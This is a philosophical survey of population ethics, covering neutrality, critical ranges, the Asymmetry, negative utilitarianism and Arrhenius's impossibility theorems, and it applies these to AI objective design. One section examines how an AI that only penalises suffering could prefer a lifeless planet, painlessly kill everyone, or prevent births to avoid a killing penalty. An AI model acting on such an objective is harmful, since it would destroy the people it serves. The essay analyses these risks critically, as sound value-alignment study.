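Rabinowicz's *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) sets out two further objections from Broome's book *Weighing Lives*. One is that appealing to incomparability looks ad hoc here. We usually appeal to it when different values clash, as they did for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. When we add a person and leave everyone else as they were, there is no obvious clash.

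The other objection concerns the edges of the neutral range. Suppose 3 is definitely inside the range, but it is vague whether 6 is above it. Then it is vague whether (5, 6) is better than (5, Ω). But (5, Ω) is definitely not better than (5, 6). If it were, it would also be better than (5, 3), which it isn't, because adding Ben at 3 is neutral. Broome holds that if it is vague whether one world is better than another, it must also be vague whether the second is better than the first. If he is right, a range with vague edges cannot contain any level that is definitely neutral.

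Broome's alternative is a single neutral level, which works like a critical level but has a vague location, so many lives are neither definitely above nor definitely below it. If the candidates for that level run from 0 to 6, it is indeterminate whether a planet with one person at 5 is better than a lifeless planet. On the incomparability view, the inhabited planet is instead definitely neither better nor worse.

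If we give up the view that adding good lives is neutral in value, we have to count the effects of our policies on population, even though we do not know how to value them. Discounting later welfare would make these effects smaller, but Broome rejects it because it would make the thousands of killings in Caesar's Gallic Wars worse than the millions in the Second World War. He suggests that part of the intuition may survive as a claim about responsibility, since a childless couple, and perhaps even a whole society, might have no duty to improve the world by having children.

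### Whether greed is a defect

Rabinowicz defends incomparability by separating two meanings of "neutral". In the stronger sense, a neutral change leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, so it could not cancel anything. The weaker sense requires only that the change, by itself, makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome introduced the intuition in the weaker sense, but the decomposition principle is plausible only for the stronger one. The world with Ben is not exactly as good as the world without him, so we have no reason to expect that adding him will leave other comparisons unchanged.

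This reply shows that greedy neutrality is consistent, but it means giving up what Broome most wants, which is to be able to ignore changes in population. However, Rabinowicz also shows that Broome's own view does no better here. Suppose that in the first world Ana and Ben live at 30 and 40, and in the second they and a hundred other people all live at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the first world scores 29 + 39 = 68 and the second scores 102 × 2 = 204, so the second is better. If the neutral level is 3, the scores are 64 and 0, so the first is better. If the neutral level is vague and could be either number, it is indeterminate whether the second world is worse, despite Ana's and Ben's large losses. If it is absurd that global warming might be incomparable with its absence, it seems almost as absurd that there might be no fact about which is better. Broome accepts that choosing is equally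 difficult on both views.

Rabinowicz argues against the symmetry of vagueness with an example from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect, except that one is a better speaker. It is vague whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher, so it is vague whether the better speaker is the better philosopher. But the worse speaker is definitely not the better philosopher. So it can be vague whether one thing is better than another even when the second is definitely not better than the first. Ben's case has the same structure, with a single feature that may improve the world but could not make it worse.

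To answer the charge that incomparability is ad hoc, Rabinowicz analyses value in terms of the preferences we ought to have. One thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and the two are on a par if we may prefer either. Some people want a new life to be added only if it would be very good, and others set a lower bar. If several of these preferences are permissible, we may rank some worlds either way, and no clash of values is needed to explain why. Rabinowicz thinks it would be dogmatic to insist that only one ranking is permissible. In a passage quoted in Qizilbash's *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Broome replied that opposite preferences may be permissible in matters of taste but hardly in moral matters. Rabinowicz's analysis makes progress on the question but doesn't fully answer it, because it leaves unexplained why either preference is permissible in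 this case.

Qizilbash discusses another view, that parity is a rough kind of equality. An excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal may be on a par. Improving the French meal slightly does not make it better than the Italian one, but improving it a lot does. When this view is applied to population, the neutral range consists of merely satisfactory lives. Adding a flourishing life makes the world better, and adding a miserable one makes it worse.

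Broome objects that this makes the range too narrow, since most people are neutral about lives that differ a great deal in quality. Qizilbash answers that many kinds of life are merely satisfactory. He adds that the view could allow one life to be much better than another without its addition making the world much better. His reply about greed, like Rabinowicz's, is that the intuition concerns additions that affect no one else, so it never implied that we could ignore added people when others lose. That may be true, but it doesn't prevent greed. Neutrality about (5, 1), where no one else is affected, was enough to cancel Ana's loss in (4, 4) once we accepted transitivity and non-anti-egalitarianism.

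Mogensen discusses Frick's proposal for blocking that argument. Frick thinks the comparison between two worlds can depend on which other worlds are available. If the only options are (5, Ω) and (5, 1), (5, 1) is not worse than (5, Ω). If (4, 4) is also available, (5, 1) becomes worse than (5, Ω), because choosing (5, 1) would be unjust to Ben when he could have had a life at 4. Frick can then say that (4, 4) is worse than (5, Ω), as Broome expected, without contradicting neutrality.

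Mogensen answers that the three worlds could arise naturally, so they need not be options for anyone. There would then be no set of options to appeal to, and the original argument would succeed. It would also be odd if (4, 4) were worse than (5, Ω) when someone chose it but not when it came about by chance. Frick calls it worse because everyone in (4, 4) is worse off than everyone in (5, Ω), and this is true in both cases. The objection matters less for an AI that only compares its own options, because it always has a set of them. But on Frick's view such an AI could not keep one ranking of futures, because it would have to compare two futures again whenever a third became possible.

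### Scoring worlds with a critical range

We can extend neutrality to any pair of worlds by using the critical-level formula with a range of critical levels. Let the range run from 0 to 6. For each level c in it, the score of a world X is:

V_c(X) = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

X is better than Y if X scores at least as high as Y for every c in the range and higher for some c. If each world scores higher than the other for some c, they are incomparable. The empty world scores 0 for every c. Scores change at a steady rate as c rises, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

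| World | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 6 | Compared with the empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life at 7 | 7 | 1 | Better |
| One life at 5 | 5 | −1 | Incomparable |
| One life at −1 | −1 | −7 | Worse |
| One life at 7 and two at 5 | 17 | −1 | Incomparable |

The last row shows greed. A world with one person at 7 is better than the empty world, but it is no longer better if we add two people at 5, although their lives are worth living too. In general, a population is better than the empty world if its average welfare is at least 6, worse if its average is 0 or less, and incomparable with it in between. When an AI compares a lifeless future with a populated one, everyone who has already lived adds the same amount to both scores, so the test applies to the average welfare of future people alone.

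The formula gives the same numbers under different interpretations of the range. Broome could treat each c as a candidate for the one neutral level, and Rabinowicz could treat it as a preference that someone may have.

A life at exactly 0, the bottom of the range, scores 0 if c is 0 and less than 0 for every other c, so by this rule adding it makes the world worse. This is surprising if 0 represents a life in a coma. Adding a life at exactly 6, the top of the range, makes the world better, because it scores 0 if c is 6 and more than 0 for every other c. Some philosophers use a stricter rule, on which a world with a different number of people is better only if it scores higher for every c. By that rule, a world with either life added is incomparable to the world without it. Bossert and colleagues show that the two rules, which many writers had treated as the same, agree only if the range excludes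 its endpoints.

### Problems for levels and ranges

Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, argues that a single critical level makes too much depend on tiny differences. If a long, turbulent life is made worse by one hangnail's worth of pain at a time, at some point a single hangnail takes it from above the critical level to that level or below. Adding one person without that hangnail is then better than adding any number of people with it.

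A range weakens this result, since one life just above the top of the range is incomparable with a large number of lives just below it. But no number of the lower lives can be better than the higher one. With our range, if c is 6, one life at 6.1 scores 0.1, while a million lives at 5.9 score −100,000. Thornley thinks this is harmless in itself but hard to believe about very simple lives. For example, if the top of the range fell between one second of happiness and two, no number of lives with one happy second each could be better than a single life with two.

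His most serious objection to ranges is a stronger version of Broome's. Suppose ten people live at 50 in one world, and ten people live at −50 in another. The first world is obviously better. Now add 334 people at 3 to the first world. If c is 6, its score is 440 − 1,002 = −562, while the score of the miserable world is −560. The first world is no longer better, even though everyone in it has a life worth living and everyone in the other would be better off never having been born, if such comparisons make sense. The added people's lives might even contain some happiness and nothing bad. With a narrower range, we would only have to add more people. Thornley calls this Maximal Greediness, and it is harder to accept than the loss of one unit to Ana.

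Thornley also points out that a critical range creates incomparability only between populations of different sizes. Changing c, like moving the zero, does not affect how two worlds with the same number of people compare, so the one with the higher total is always better. But a life of extreme highs and lows may be incomparable with a drab life of "Muzak and potatoes", and a world containing the first life may likewise be incomparable with a world containing the second.

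Thornley starts from cases like that of a child who must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly. The child may find the trade neither worth making nor worth refusing, and taking away one pea need not settle it. Thornley suggests that many exchange rates between goods and bads are imprecise in this way. On his view, populations are incomparable because of this imprecision in weighing what lives contain, not because of a special rule about adding people. The view keeps some greed, but he argues that it avoids the most troubling cases.

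### Neutrality without an upper limit

Narveson's slogan makes no exception for sufficiently happy people. To follow it literally, we have to remove the top of the critical range and let c be any number from 0 upward. Then no population of good lives is better than the empty world, because some c is always higher than its average welfare. For example, a trillion people at 1,000 score below 0 when c is above 1,000. They are not worse than the empty world either, because they score far above 0 when c is 0. A planet of misery is still worse than a lifeless one, because its score is negative for every c.

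The drawback is that neutrality becomes even greedier. Suppose Ana lives alone at −50, and the alternative is that she and Ben both live at 100. If c is 0, the scores are −50 and 200. If c is 300, they are −350 and −400. On this formula, giving Ana a wonderful life instead of a terrible one does not make the world better if Ben also comes into existence, however good his life is.

We can avoid this by accepting that some lives would be good enough to improve the world. Bossert and colleagues prove that if we also assume that some lives are bad enough to make the world worse, that raising people's welfare never makes it worse, and that the same welfare levels are neutral whoever else exists, then the neutral levels must form a range with an upper and a lower limit. But the proof doesn't locate the upper limit, which can affect how we rank outcomes. A future in which people's welfare averages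 10 is better than a lifeless one if the upper limit is 6, but incomparable with it if the limit is 12.

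## Whether an empty world is best if only bad lives count

Neutrality concerns only lives worth living. Most people who accept it think that creating someone who will suffer terribly makes things worse. On the combined view, called the Asymmetry, adding a bad life counts against an outcome, but adding a good life does not count in its favour. This seems to make a lifeless future the best one, because any long future will contain some bad lives and, on this view, the good ones can't make up for them.

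### Two forms of the Asymmetry

Narveson first discussed the Asymmetry in 1967, and McMahan gave it its name in 1981. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, distinguishes two forms:

- The normative form is about reasons for action. If a person's life would be miserable, we have a strong moral reason not to create her. If it would be good, that alone gives us no moral reason to create her.
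- The evaluative form is about outcomes. Other things being equal, creating a miserable life makes the world worse, and creating a good life does not make it better.

Frick accepts both and thinks the second is true because the first is. But one could accept only the first and hold that a world with more good lives is better, even though no one has a duty to bring it about.

Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the evaluative form favours extinction. Suppose the last generation can either have children or let humanity die out, and would be equally happy either way. Among the billions of people who might follow, a few would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". It would therefore be better to have no children.

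### The missing premise

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that this conclusion follows only with the decomposition principle, on which adding something neutral to something bad gives a bad result. People who accept the Asymmetry already have reason to reject that principle, because neutral additions can be "greedy", meaning that they can cancel out the badness of what they are added to. Nebel also rejects the principle, on different grounds.

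Mogensen also gives a direct argument, which he credits to an unpublished manuscript by Tomi Francis. It compares three worlds.

| World | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana | 5 | Ω | Ω |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

1. Adding Ben and Carla at 1 is neutral, so (5, Ω, Ω) is not better than (5, 1, 1).
2. (5, −1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1), because the same people exist in both and Carla gains 4 while Ben loses only 2.
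3. If (5, Ω, Ω) were better than (5, −1, 5), it would also be better than (5, 1, 1), which contradicts the first step.
4. So (5, Ω, Ω) is not better than (5, −1, 5), although the latter adds a bad life and the only other addition is neutral.

The second step is the easiest to resist. Ben loses 2 units, which takes him from a life worth living to one that is not. Someone who holds that avoiding bad lives always takes priority over improving good ones would rank (5, −1, 5) below (5, 1, 1), and could then agree with Holtug that extinction is better. But the Asymmetry does not require this priority, because it applies only to adding people, not to trade-offs between people who exist either way. The second step is therefore consistent with the Asymmetry, and Mogensen's argument requires only that consistency.

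The critical range with no upper limit leads to the same result, because Ben and Carla's average welfare is above 0. As long as future lives were good on average, their value would give an AI that used this range no reason either to end humanity or to save it.

### Benatar's argument about a single life

David Benatar applies similar reasoning within one life. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he relies on four claims:

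- The presence of pain is bad.
- The presence of pleasure is good.
- The absence of pain is good, even if no one exists to enjoy it.
- The absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives someone who exists.

Benatar argues that if Ana exists, the pain in her life is a disadvantage compared with never existing. Her pleasures are no advantage, because if she had never existed, no one would have missed them. He concludes that coming into existence is worse than never existing for anyone whose life contains any pain. Since that includes everyone, he thinks it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

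Mogensen grants the four claims and tests the last step with three possible lives, each divided into two periods.

| Ana's life | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| She never exists | – | – |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Great happiness, then mild suffering | 5 | −1 |

Benatar says that a life with some pleasure and no suffering is "neither a harm nor a benefit", so never existing is not better for Ana than the life at (1, 1). But the life at (5, −1) seems better for her than the one at (1, 1), because the extra happiness far outweighs the suffering. If never existing were better for her than (5, −1), it would also be better than (1, 1), which Benatar denies. So never existing can't be better for her than the life at (5, −1), even though that life contains pain.

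To avoid this, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to endure pain at one time for greater happiness at another. A hiker who accepts sore feet for a view she will love would then be making a mistake.

Benatar also says that we should be indifferent between the painless life and never existing. If he means that the two are exactly as good for Ana, his position is even worse, because the life at (5, −1) is better than the painless one and so would be better for her than never existing. He therefore needs a weaker kind of neutrality, on which the painless life and nonexistence are incomparable, but that kind can cancel something bad. This shows that Benatar cannot get from "every life contains some pain" to "every life is worse than none", but not that most lives are worth living.

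### Views on which nothing beats an empty world

Negative utilitarianism doesn't need the decomposition principle, because it gives happiness no weight anywhere. Mogensen defines it as the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more total ill-being, the negative side of welfare. The view comes from remarks by the philosopher Karl Popper, who later rejected this reading of them.

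The Asymmetry and negative utilitarianism differ on ordinary lives. Suppose a life contains 90 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Under the Asymmetry, adding this life is neutral because the life as a whole is worth living. Under negative utilitarianism, adding it makes the world worse by 1 because only suffering counts. Total suffering can't fall below zero, and an empty world has none, so on this view no world can be better than an empty one.

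In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart turned this into an objection. He imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on, so negative utilitarianism implies that it would be better if someone used the weapon.

Simon Knutsson replied that the argument overlooks animals. Killing every human would minimise human suffering, but it might increase total suffering, depending on what happened to the animals left behind. Mogensen agrees, and thinks Smart should have described a weapon that destroys all welfare subjects. Smart came close to this when he called the weapon's user a "world-exploder" and the saviour of the animals too. If the weapon destroys all welfare subjects, no animals are left behind and Knutsson's reply no longer applies.

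Negative utilitarianism belongs to a wider family, sometimes called minimalist views, which hold that no outcome is better than one without problems. Knutsson's survey (2016) describes two other minimalist views. Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism implies that creating a desire and then satisfying it adds nothing that was missing before, and Fehige states that "nothing can be better than an empty world". Lukas Gloor's tranquilism holds that an experience is already perfect if the person having it finds nothing wrong with it. On this view, if only experiences matter, dreamless sleep and an empty world are also perfect.

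"Perfect" here means only that nothing could be better. A populated world in which no one ever felt distress would be equally good, so a minimalist need not regard emptiness as her ideal. But if even one of a trillion people living in paradise once has a mild headache, the empty world is better.

Minimalists have two replies to this case. The first is that we may be reacting to the thought of ending something that already exists. They ask us to imagine instead that we are deciding whether to create the paradise, when no one is waiting to be born and we know that someone there will suffer. The second is that other theories have similar implications. On the total view, if the happiness and suffering in a rich and varied world balance exactly, one more headache makes that world worse than nothing. The total view also accepts any amount of torment if enough other people are happy.

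The second reply shows that minimalism isn't the only view with implications that are hard to accept, but it doesn't make the minimalists' own verdict much easier to believe. The person with the headache would probably think her life easily worth it. Minimalism is more persuasive about extreme suffering. Knutsson quotes the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who could not see how anything good might counterbalance the fate of a child slowly tormented to death.

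### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

One can reach Hedenius's view without assuming that happiness counts for nothing. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, presents an argument that some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them makes an outcome worse, however many good lives we add with it. The argument assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive and that it satisfies existence independence, so that unaffected people make no difference. It then adds two premises:

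- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- However many good lives we add, and however good they are, adding enough slightly bad lives with them makes the outcome worse.

Each premise seems plausible by itself. The argument combines them as follows:

1. A single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one tortured life were at least as good as a thousand slightly bad ones, two would be at least as good as two thousand, and so on. Every number of tortured lives would then be at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, contrary to the first premise.
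2. Take any population of good lives. By the second premise, adding it together with enough slightly bad lives makes the outcome worse.
3. By step 1, replacing those slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes the outcome worse still.
4. So adding the good lives together with one tortured life makes the outcome worse, no matter how many good lives there are.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. Giving up completeness does little to avoid it, because the other assumptions still imply that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. A total utilitarian would reject the first premise. On her view, ten billion lives at −1,000 are exactly as bad as a hundred trillion lives at −0.1, so more than a hundred trillion of the milder lives would be worse. One could also reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives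 could outweigh them.

Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with the conclusion is that it appears to support extinction, since someone in the future will almost certainly live a tortured life. He adds that one could reserve the term "tortured life" for suffering so extreme that we can't be confident anyone will ever experience it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, he said that he still suspects human extinction would be very bad, but that arguments like these should make us less certain.

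The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the conclusion need not favour extinction. The conclusion compares tortured lives with good ones, but leaves open how bad it is to kill people, violate their rights or frustrate their desires, which could be comparably bad. Surviving humans might also reduce wild animals' suffering, or prevent a worse future in which sentient life dies out and evolves again. The paper also questions whether extinction would be bad if it happened because everyone freely chose not to have children.

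The point about killing is a good answer to Smart's weapon, but it does not apply when we compare a lifeless planet with an inhabited one and no one has to die to bring either about. The inhabited planet still ranks below the lifeless one if it contains a single tortured life, unless its inhabitants would prevent comparable suffering elsewhere.

### Reasons instead of rankings

Frick's defence of the Asymmetry starts from reasons for action. He compares having a child with making a promise. We have a reason not to make a promise we will be unable to keep, but we have no reason to make one just because we could keep it. Similarly, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but owning one is not a reason to go.

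He captures this with a principle he calls the Threshold Requirement: we have a moral reason to ensure that, if we create a person, her life is at least worth living. We can comply either by creating no one or by creating someone whose life is worth living. If a child's life would be miserable whatever we did, we can comply only by not creating her, so we have a reason not to. If her life would be good, we comply whether or not we create her, so the requirement gives us no reason to prefer either.

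Frick acknowledges that a standard of this kind has the asymmetry built in, because failing it counts against an act but meeting it does not count in favour. He therefore argues separately that we have no reason to create happy people. On his account, happiness matters because people matter, so if someone never exists, there is no one whose lack of happiness could be a concern.

This is the most contested part of his defence. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that the article version, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020), conflates two distinctions when it contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern people. One could agree that happiness matters for people's sake and still think it good that more people exist to enjoy it. *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell, 2025) is also critical, though it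 finds the account more plausible than its predecessors.

Moving from outcomes to reasons does not by itself answer Holtug. If a future would contain billions of good lives and a few miserable ones, the Threshold Requirement gives us reasons not to create the miserable people but none to create the others. Frick denies that his view leads to anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, but others draw that conclusion from the normative form. McMahan's *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024) responds to Christopher Belshaw, who argues that the reasons behind the Asymmetry also make it wrong to create people with good lives.

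Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, shows how much depends on the exact rule for choosing. One well-known rule is to choose the option with the least total harm to the people who exist in it. The harm to a person in an option is the most by which she could have been better off in another option, with nonexistence counted as 0. Creating someone at −1 involves a harm of 1, and creating someone at 10 involves none, so the rule gives the verdicts of the Asymmetry.

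But suppose we can create three people, two with welfare 10 and one with welfare −1. Creating them involves a harm of 1 and creating no one involves none, so the rule forbids creating them. Now suppose a coin toss will determine Eve's welfare, which will be 100 if the coin lands on heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. If we minimise expected harm, we must not create her, however unlikely the coin is to land on its edge. Since anyone might have a bad life, minimising expected harm means never creating anyone.

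Thomas connects these two cases. Suppose we can create Ana, Ben and Carla. Two of them would have a welfare of 10 and one would have −1, and each is equally likely to be the one at −1, so each has an expected welfare of about 6.3. If we may take a gamble like this for one person, it is hard to see why we may not take it for all three, even though one of them is certain to have the bad life.

He makes this precise with three principles. Under the first, we should treat two choices alike if each person faces the same chances in both. Under the second, we should also treat them alike if, however the uncertainty turns out, the same number of people face each set of possible welfare levels. Under the third, multiplying the number of people in every option by the same factor should make no difference. Given these principles, a rule for one-person gambles determines a rule for whole populations,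 and vice versa.

Thomas tentatively favours two parallel rules. The first, for gambles, is that we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad in expectation, and may but need not create people whose lives would be good in expectation. The second, for populations without uncertainty, is the same but uses average welfare instead of expected welfare. An AI following these rules could permissibly choose either a lifeless future or one in which people's welfare averages 2, but it would have to choose the lifeless future if the average were −2.

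The rules do not settle whether we may create people when doing so makes those who exist anyway worse off. Suppose Adam would have a welfare level of 10 if he lived alone, and 9 if two others also existed, each at 9. On what Thomas calls the hard version of the Asymmetry, we must not create the others, because Adam would be worse off. On the soft version we may, because their good lives can justify his loss, though they don't require us to impose it. Thomas does not choose between them, but the hard version would forbid the present generation from accepting even a small sacrifice for human survival.

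This approach also gives up a single ranking of options. Consider three possibilities for Adam, Eve and Cain.

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Ω | Ω |
| Second | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Third | 95 | 125 | 125 |

In pairwise choices, the harm-minimising rule requires choosing the second over the first, because Adam gains. It requires choosing the third over the second, because Eve and Cain gain more than Adam loses. But it requires choosing the first over the third, because Adam would lose in the third and the others would not be harmed by never existing. Thomas accepts such cycles in what we ought to choose, but agrees that "better than" is transitive.

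To choose from all the options at once, Thomas borrows a method from voting theory. It links options in chains, where we have a reason to prefer each option to the one before, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest reason. The method rules out an option if a chain from it to some other option is stronger than any chain back. With the strengths he uses to illustrate cases like this one, the second option is ruled out and the other two are permissible.

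### An AI that only penalises suffering

A designer might think the safest objective for an AI is one that penalises suffering and gives no credit for anything else. It could penalise all suffering, as a negative utilitarian would, or only lives that are bad overall. The table compares both objectives with total welfare.

| Future | All suffering penalised | Only bad lives penalised | Total welfare |
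|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A billion people, each with 90 units of happiness and 1 of suffering | −1,000,000,000 | 0 | 89,000,000,000 |
| The same, plus one person with 100 units of suffering and no happiness | −1,000,000,100 | −100 | 88,999,999,900 |
| A thousand people, each with 100 units of suffering and no happiness | −100,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |

Both penalties rank the lifeless future highest, though the second ties it with a billion good lives. The first also ranks a thousand people in unrelieved misery above a billion flourishing people, because small amounts of suffering add up across a large population. Under the first penalty, the AI could cure nearly every disease and still prefer a lifeless planet, because a single remaining unit of suffering would give a score of −1, while the lifeless planet scores 0.

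The second objective avoids the worst of this, but it still ranks the populated future below the lifeless one if even one life is miserable. It also ignores improvements to lives that are already good. If each of the billion people had 200 units of happiness instead of 90, the score would still be 0. This is the version of neutrality that treats all good lives as equally good to add, however happy they are, and it conflicts with the principle of personal good. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry but treats good lives as incomparable with nonexistence could not express her view as a single score like this.

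Now suppose the billion people are already alive, and each has 1 unit of suffering ahead of them. Under the first objective, killing them all painlessly would score 0. Killing them in a way that caused each half a unit of suffering would score −500 million, which is still higher than the −1 billion for leaving them alone. The designer could add a large penalty for killing, but the AI might then prevent anyone from having children, which would empty the planet within a lifetime without incurring the penalty.

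The ranking alone does not justify any of these acts. An AI would also need a rule that it should bring about the highest-ranked outcome by whatever means are available. Mogensen makes a related point about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens leave when they learn of this, and many readers sympathise with them even though leaving does nothing for the child. Mogensen thinks we sympathise because we believe it is wrong to use the child in this way, whether or not the city's happiness outweighs her suffering.

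Knutsson holds that the future has a lower expected value than an empty one, but he rejects violence and argues for trying to make whatever future we have less bad. Minimalists also have practical reasons for restraint. An attempt to end all life could fail and leave the survivors worse off, or provoke conflict with people whose help minimalists need to prevent extreme suffering.

These practical reasons would restrain an AI only as long as it thought such an attempt might backfire. A prohibition on killing would still restrain an AI that was confident of success, but only if the AI treated it as a limit on what it may do and not as one more factor to weigh in the score.

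## What the impossibility theorems prove about AI objectives

Each ranking considered so far has an implication that is hard to accept. An AI that penalises all suffering prefers a lifeless planet to a flourishing one, and an AI that follows the average view has to know how well people lived in the Bronze Age. Parfit hoped someone would find a theory without such flaws, which he called Theory X. Greaves describes how later philosophers instead proved impossibility theorems, each of which shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition in a list of plausible ones. An AI's objective ranks outcomes, so the theorems apply to it too.

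### The Repugnant Conclusion and the mere addition paradox

On the total view, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people at a welfare of 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, so two trillion people at a welfare of 1 would be better.

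Giving up the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because Parfit also reached it by steps that do not mention totals. This second argument is the mere addition paradox. It starts from three populations:

- A has ten people at 100.
- A+ has the same ten people at 100, and ten others at 40.
- B has all twenty people at 75.

The extra people in A+ have good lives and do not make the first ten people worse off, so A+ does not seem worse than A. B seems better than A+, because average welfare is higher (75 instead of 70) and equally shared. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains, B is then better than A, as long as all these populations are comparable. We can repeat these steps starting from B, adding twenty more people. If we keep going, we reach a vast population whose lives are barely worth living but which, by this reasoning, is better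 than A.

Someone who thinks that adding people makes outcomes incomparable can resist the argument at its first step. If A+ is incomparable with A, it is not worse than A, but B can be better than A+ without being better than A. The next argument is harder to resist this way.

### A proof with four conditions

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out four conditions that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved to be incompatible. Other things being equal, they require the following:

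- **Quality:** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
- **Dominance Addition:** If we add people with good lives and also make everyone else better off, the result is not worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** Take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any group at the high level. For some larger group at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level instead.
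- **Egalitarian Dominance:** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

Let A be a population of the kind that the Quality condition requires to exist. Suppose it has ten people at level 100, that levels 1, 2 and 3 all count as very low, and that 9,990 extra people are enough for Inequality Aversion to apply.

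| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 101, and 9,990 others at 1 |
| B | 10,000 people at 2 |
| D | 10,000 people at 3 |

The conditions then rank these worlds in a circle:

1. D is better than B, by Egalitarian Dominance.
2. B is at least as good as A+, by Inequality Aversion applied to the levels 101, 2 and 1.
3. A+ is not worse than A, by Dominance Addition. In a complete ranking, this means that A+ is at least as good as A.
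4. A is at least as good as D, by Quality.

By transitivity, steps 2, 3 and 4 make B at least as good as D, which contradicts step 1. If A needs more than ten people, or the extra group needs more than 9,990, the same argument works with larger populations, because Quality applies to D whatever its size.

Dominance Addition is weaker than the first step of Parfit's paradox, since the original ten people gain from the change. The proof also works for incomplete rankings, because steps 4, 1 and 2 imply that A is better than A+, which directly contradicts Dominance Addition. So we cannot satisfy all four conditions just by saying that some populations are incomparable.

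Every formula therefore violates at least one condition. The last row of the table uses the view that orders good lives from best off to worst off and gives each one less weight than the one before. Here each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1.

| Formula | A | A+ | B | D | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | Quality |
| Average | 100 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
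| Critical level of 4 | 960 | −29,000 | −20,000 | −10,000 | Dominance Addition |
| Shrinking weights | 676 | 687 | 22 | 33 | Inequality Aversion |

None of these formulas contradicts itself. Each one produces a consistent ranking by rejecting something that seemed plausible.

### The empty world is not part of the cycle

All four worlds in the proof have people in them. The same seems to be true of Arrhenius's other main theorems. Knutsson (2024) lists six of them, which use twelve conditions in all. He and Eckersley spell out eight of the twelve, and Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, spells out three more. None of these eleven mentions an empty world. Some apply to additions to "any population X", and X could be empty. But even then, these conditions compare two groups of people that we might add to X, so both resulting worlds are populated.

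One simple, consistent rule for comparing an empty world with populated ones is that a populated world is better if its total welfare is positive, worse if it is negative, and equally good if it is zero. This rule may not be correct. Thornley asks whether a population of two million people with wonderful lives and one million with awful lives is better than one "in which no one lives at all", and counts this among the less certain cases.

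A rule like this sorts populations into three groups without ranking them within each group. A, A+, B and D are all better than the empty world, so the rule doesn't tell an AI which of the four to prefer. The contradiction appears only when we extend the ranking to all populations and require it to meet the four conditions. Leaving the empty world out of the ranking would not resolve the contradiction, because the cycle would remain.

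Where an AI ranks a lifeless planet can still affect which condition it gives up. Suppose a designer ranks A above the planet and D below it, as the critical-level formula does. B is worse than D, so it must also rank below the planet. If the AI ranks A+ no higher than B, it violates Dominance Addition. If it ranks A+ above B, it violates Inequality Aversion. The designer's judgement about the planet is consistent, but it leaves fewer options for ranking the other outcomes.

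### Eckersley's argument against certain objectives

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. Such a function gives every outcome a single number. Because any set of numbers can be put in order, the function always produces a complete and transitive ranking. It must therefore violate one of Arrhenius's conditions.

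Eckersley thinks the same tensions between objectives are already present in systems short of superintelligence, though the stakes are lower than in a choice about the whole future. Software that allocates doctors' time has to trade off the length and quality of different people's lives, and may affect whether they have children. Weapons systems might have to weigh the lives of civilians and combatants on both sides.

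The theorem is compatible with a coherent single objective function, such as one that follows the total view. Eckersley's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that we do not know which condition to reject and should not build systems that act as if we did. He says settling the matter now would be irresponsible, given how uncertain we are and how little political agreement there is.

Greaves points out that a designer cannot, in general, avoid the theorems by giving the AI rules about what to choose instead of a ranking of outcomes. This is because Arrhenius also proved versions of the theorems in which "ought to choose rather than" replaces "is better than".

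Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain and considers two ways to do this. One is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. The other is a probability distribution over complete rankings, so that an AI might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another.

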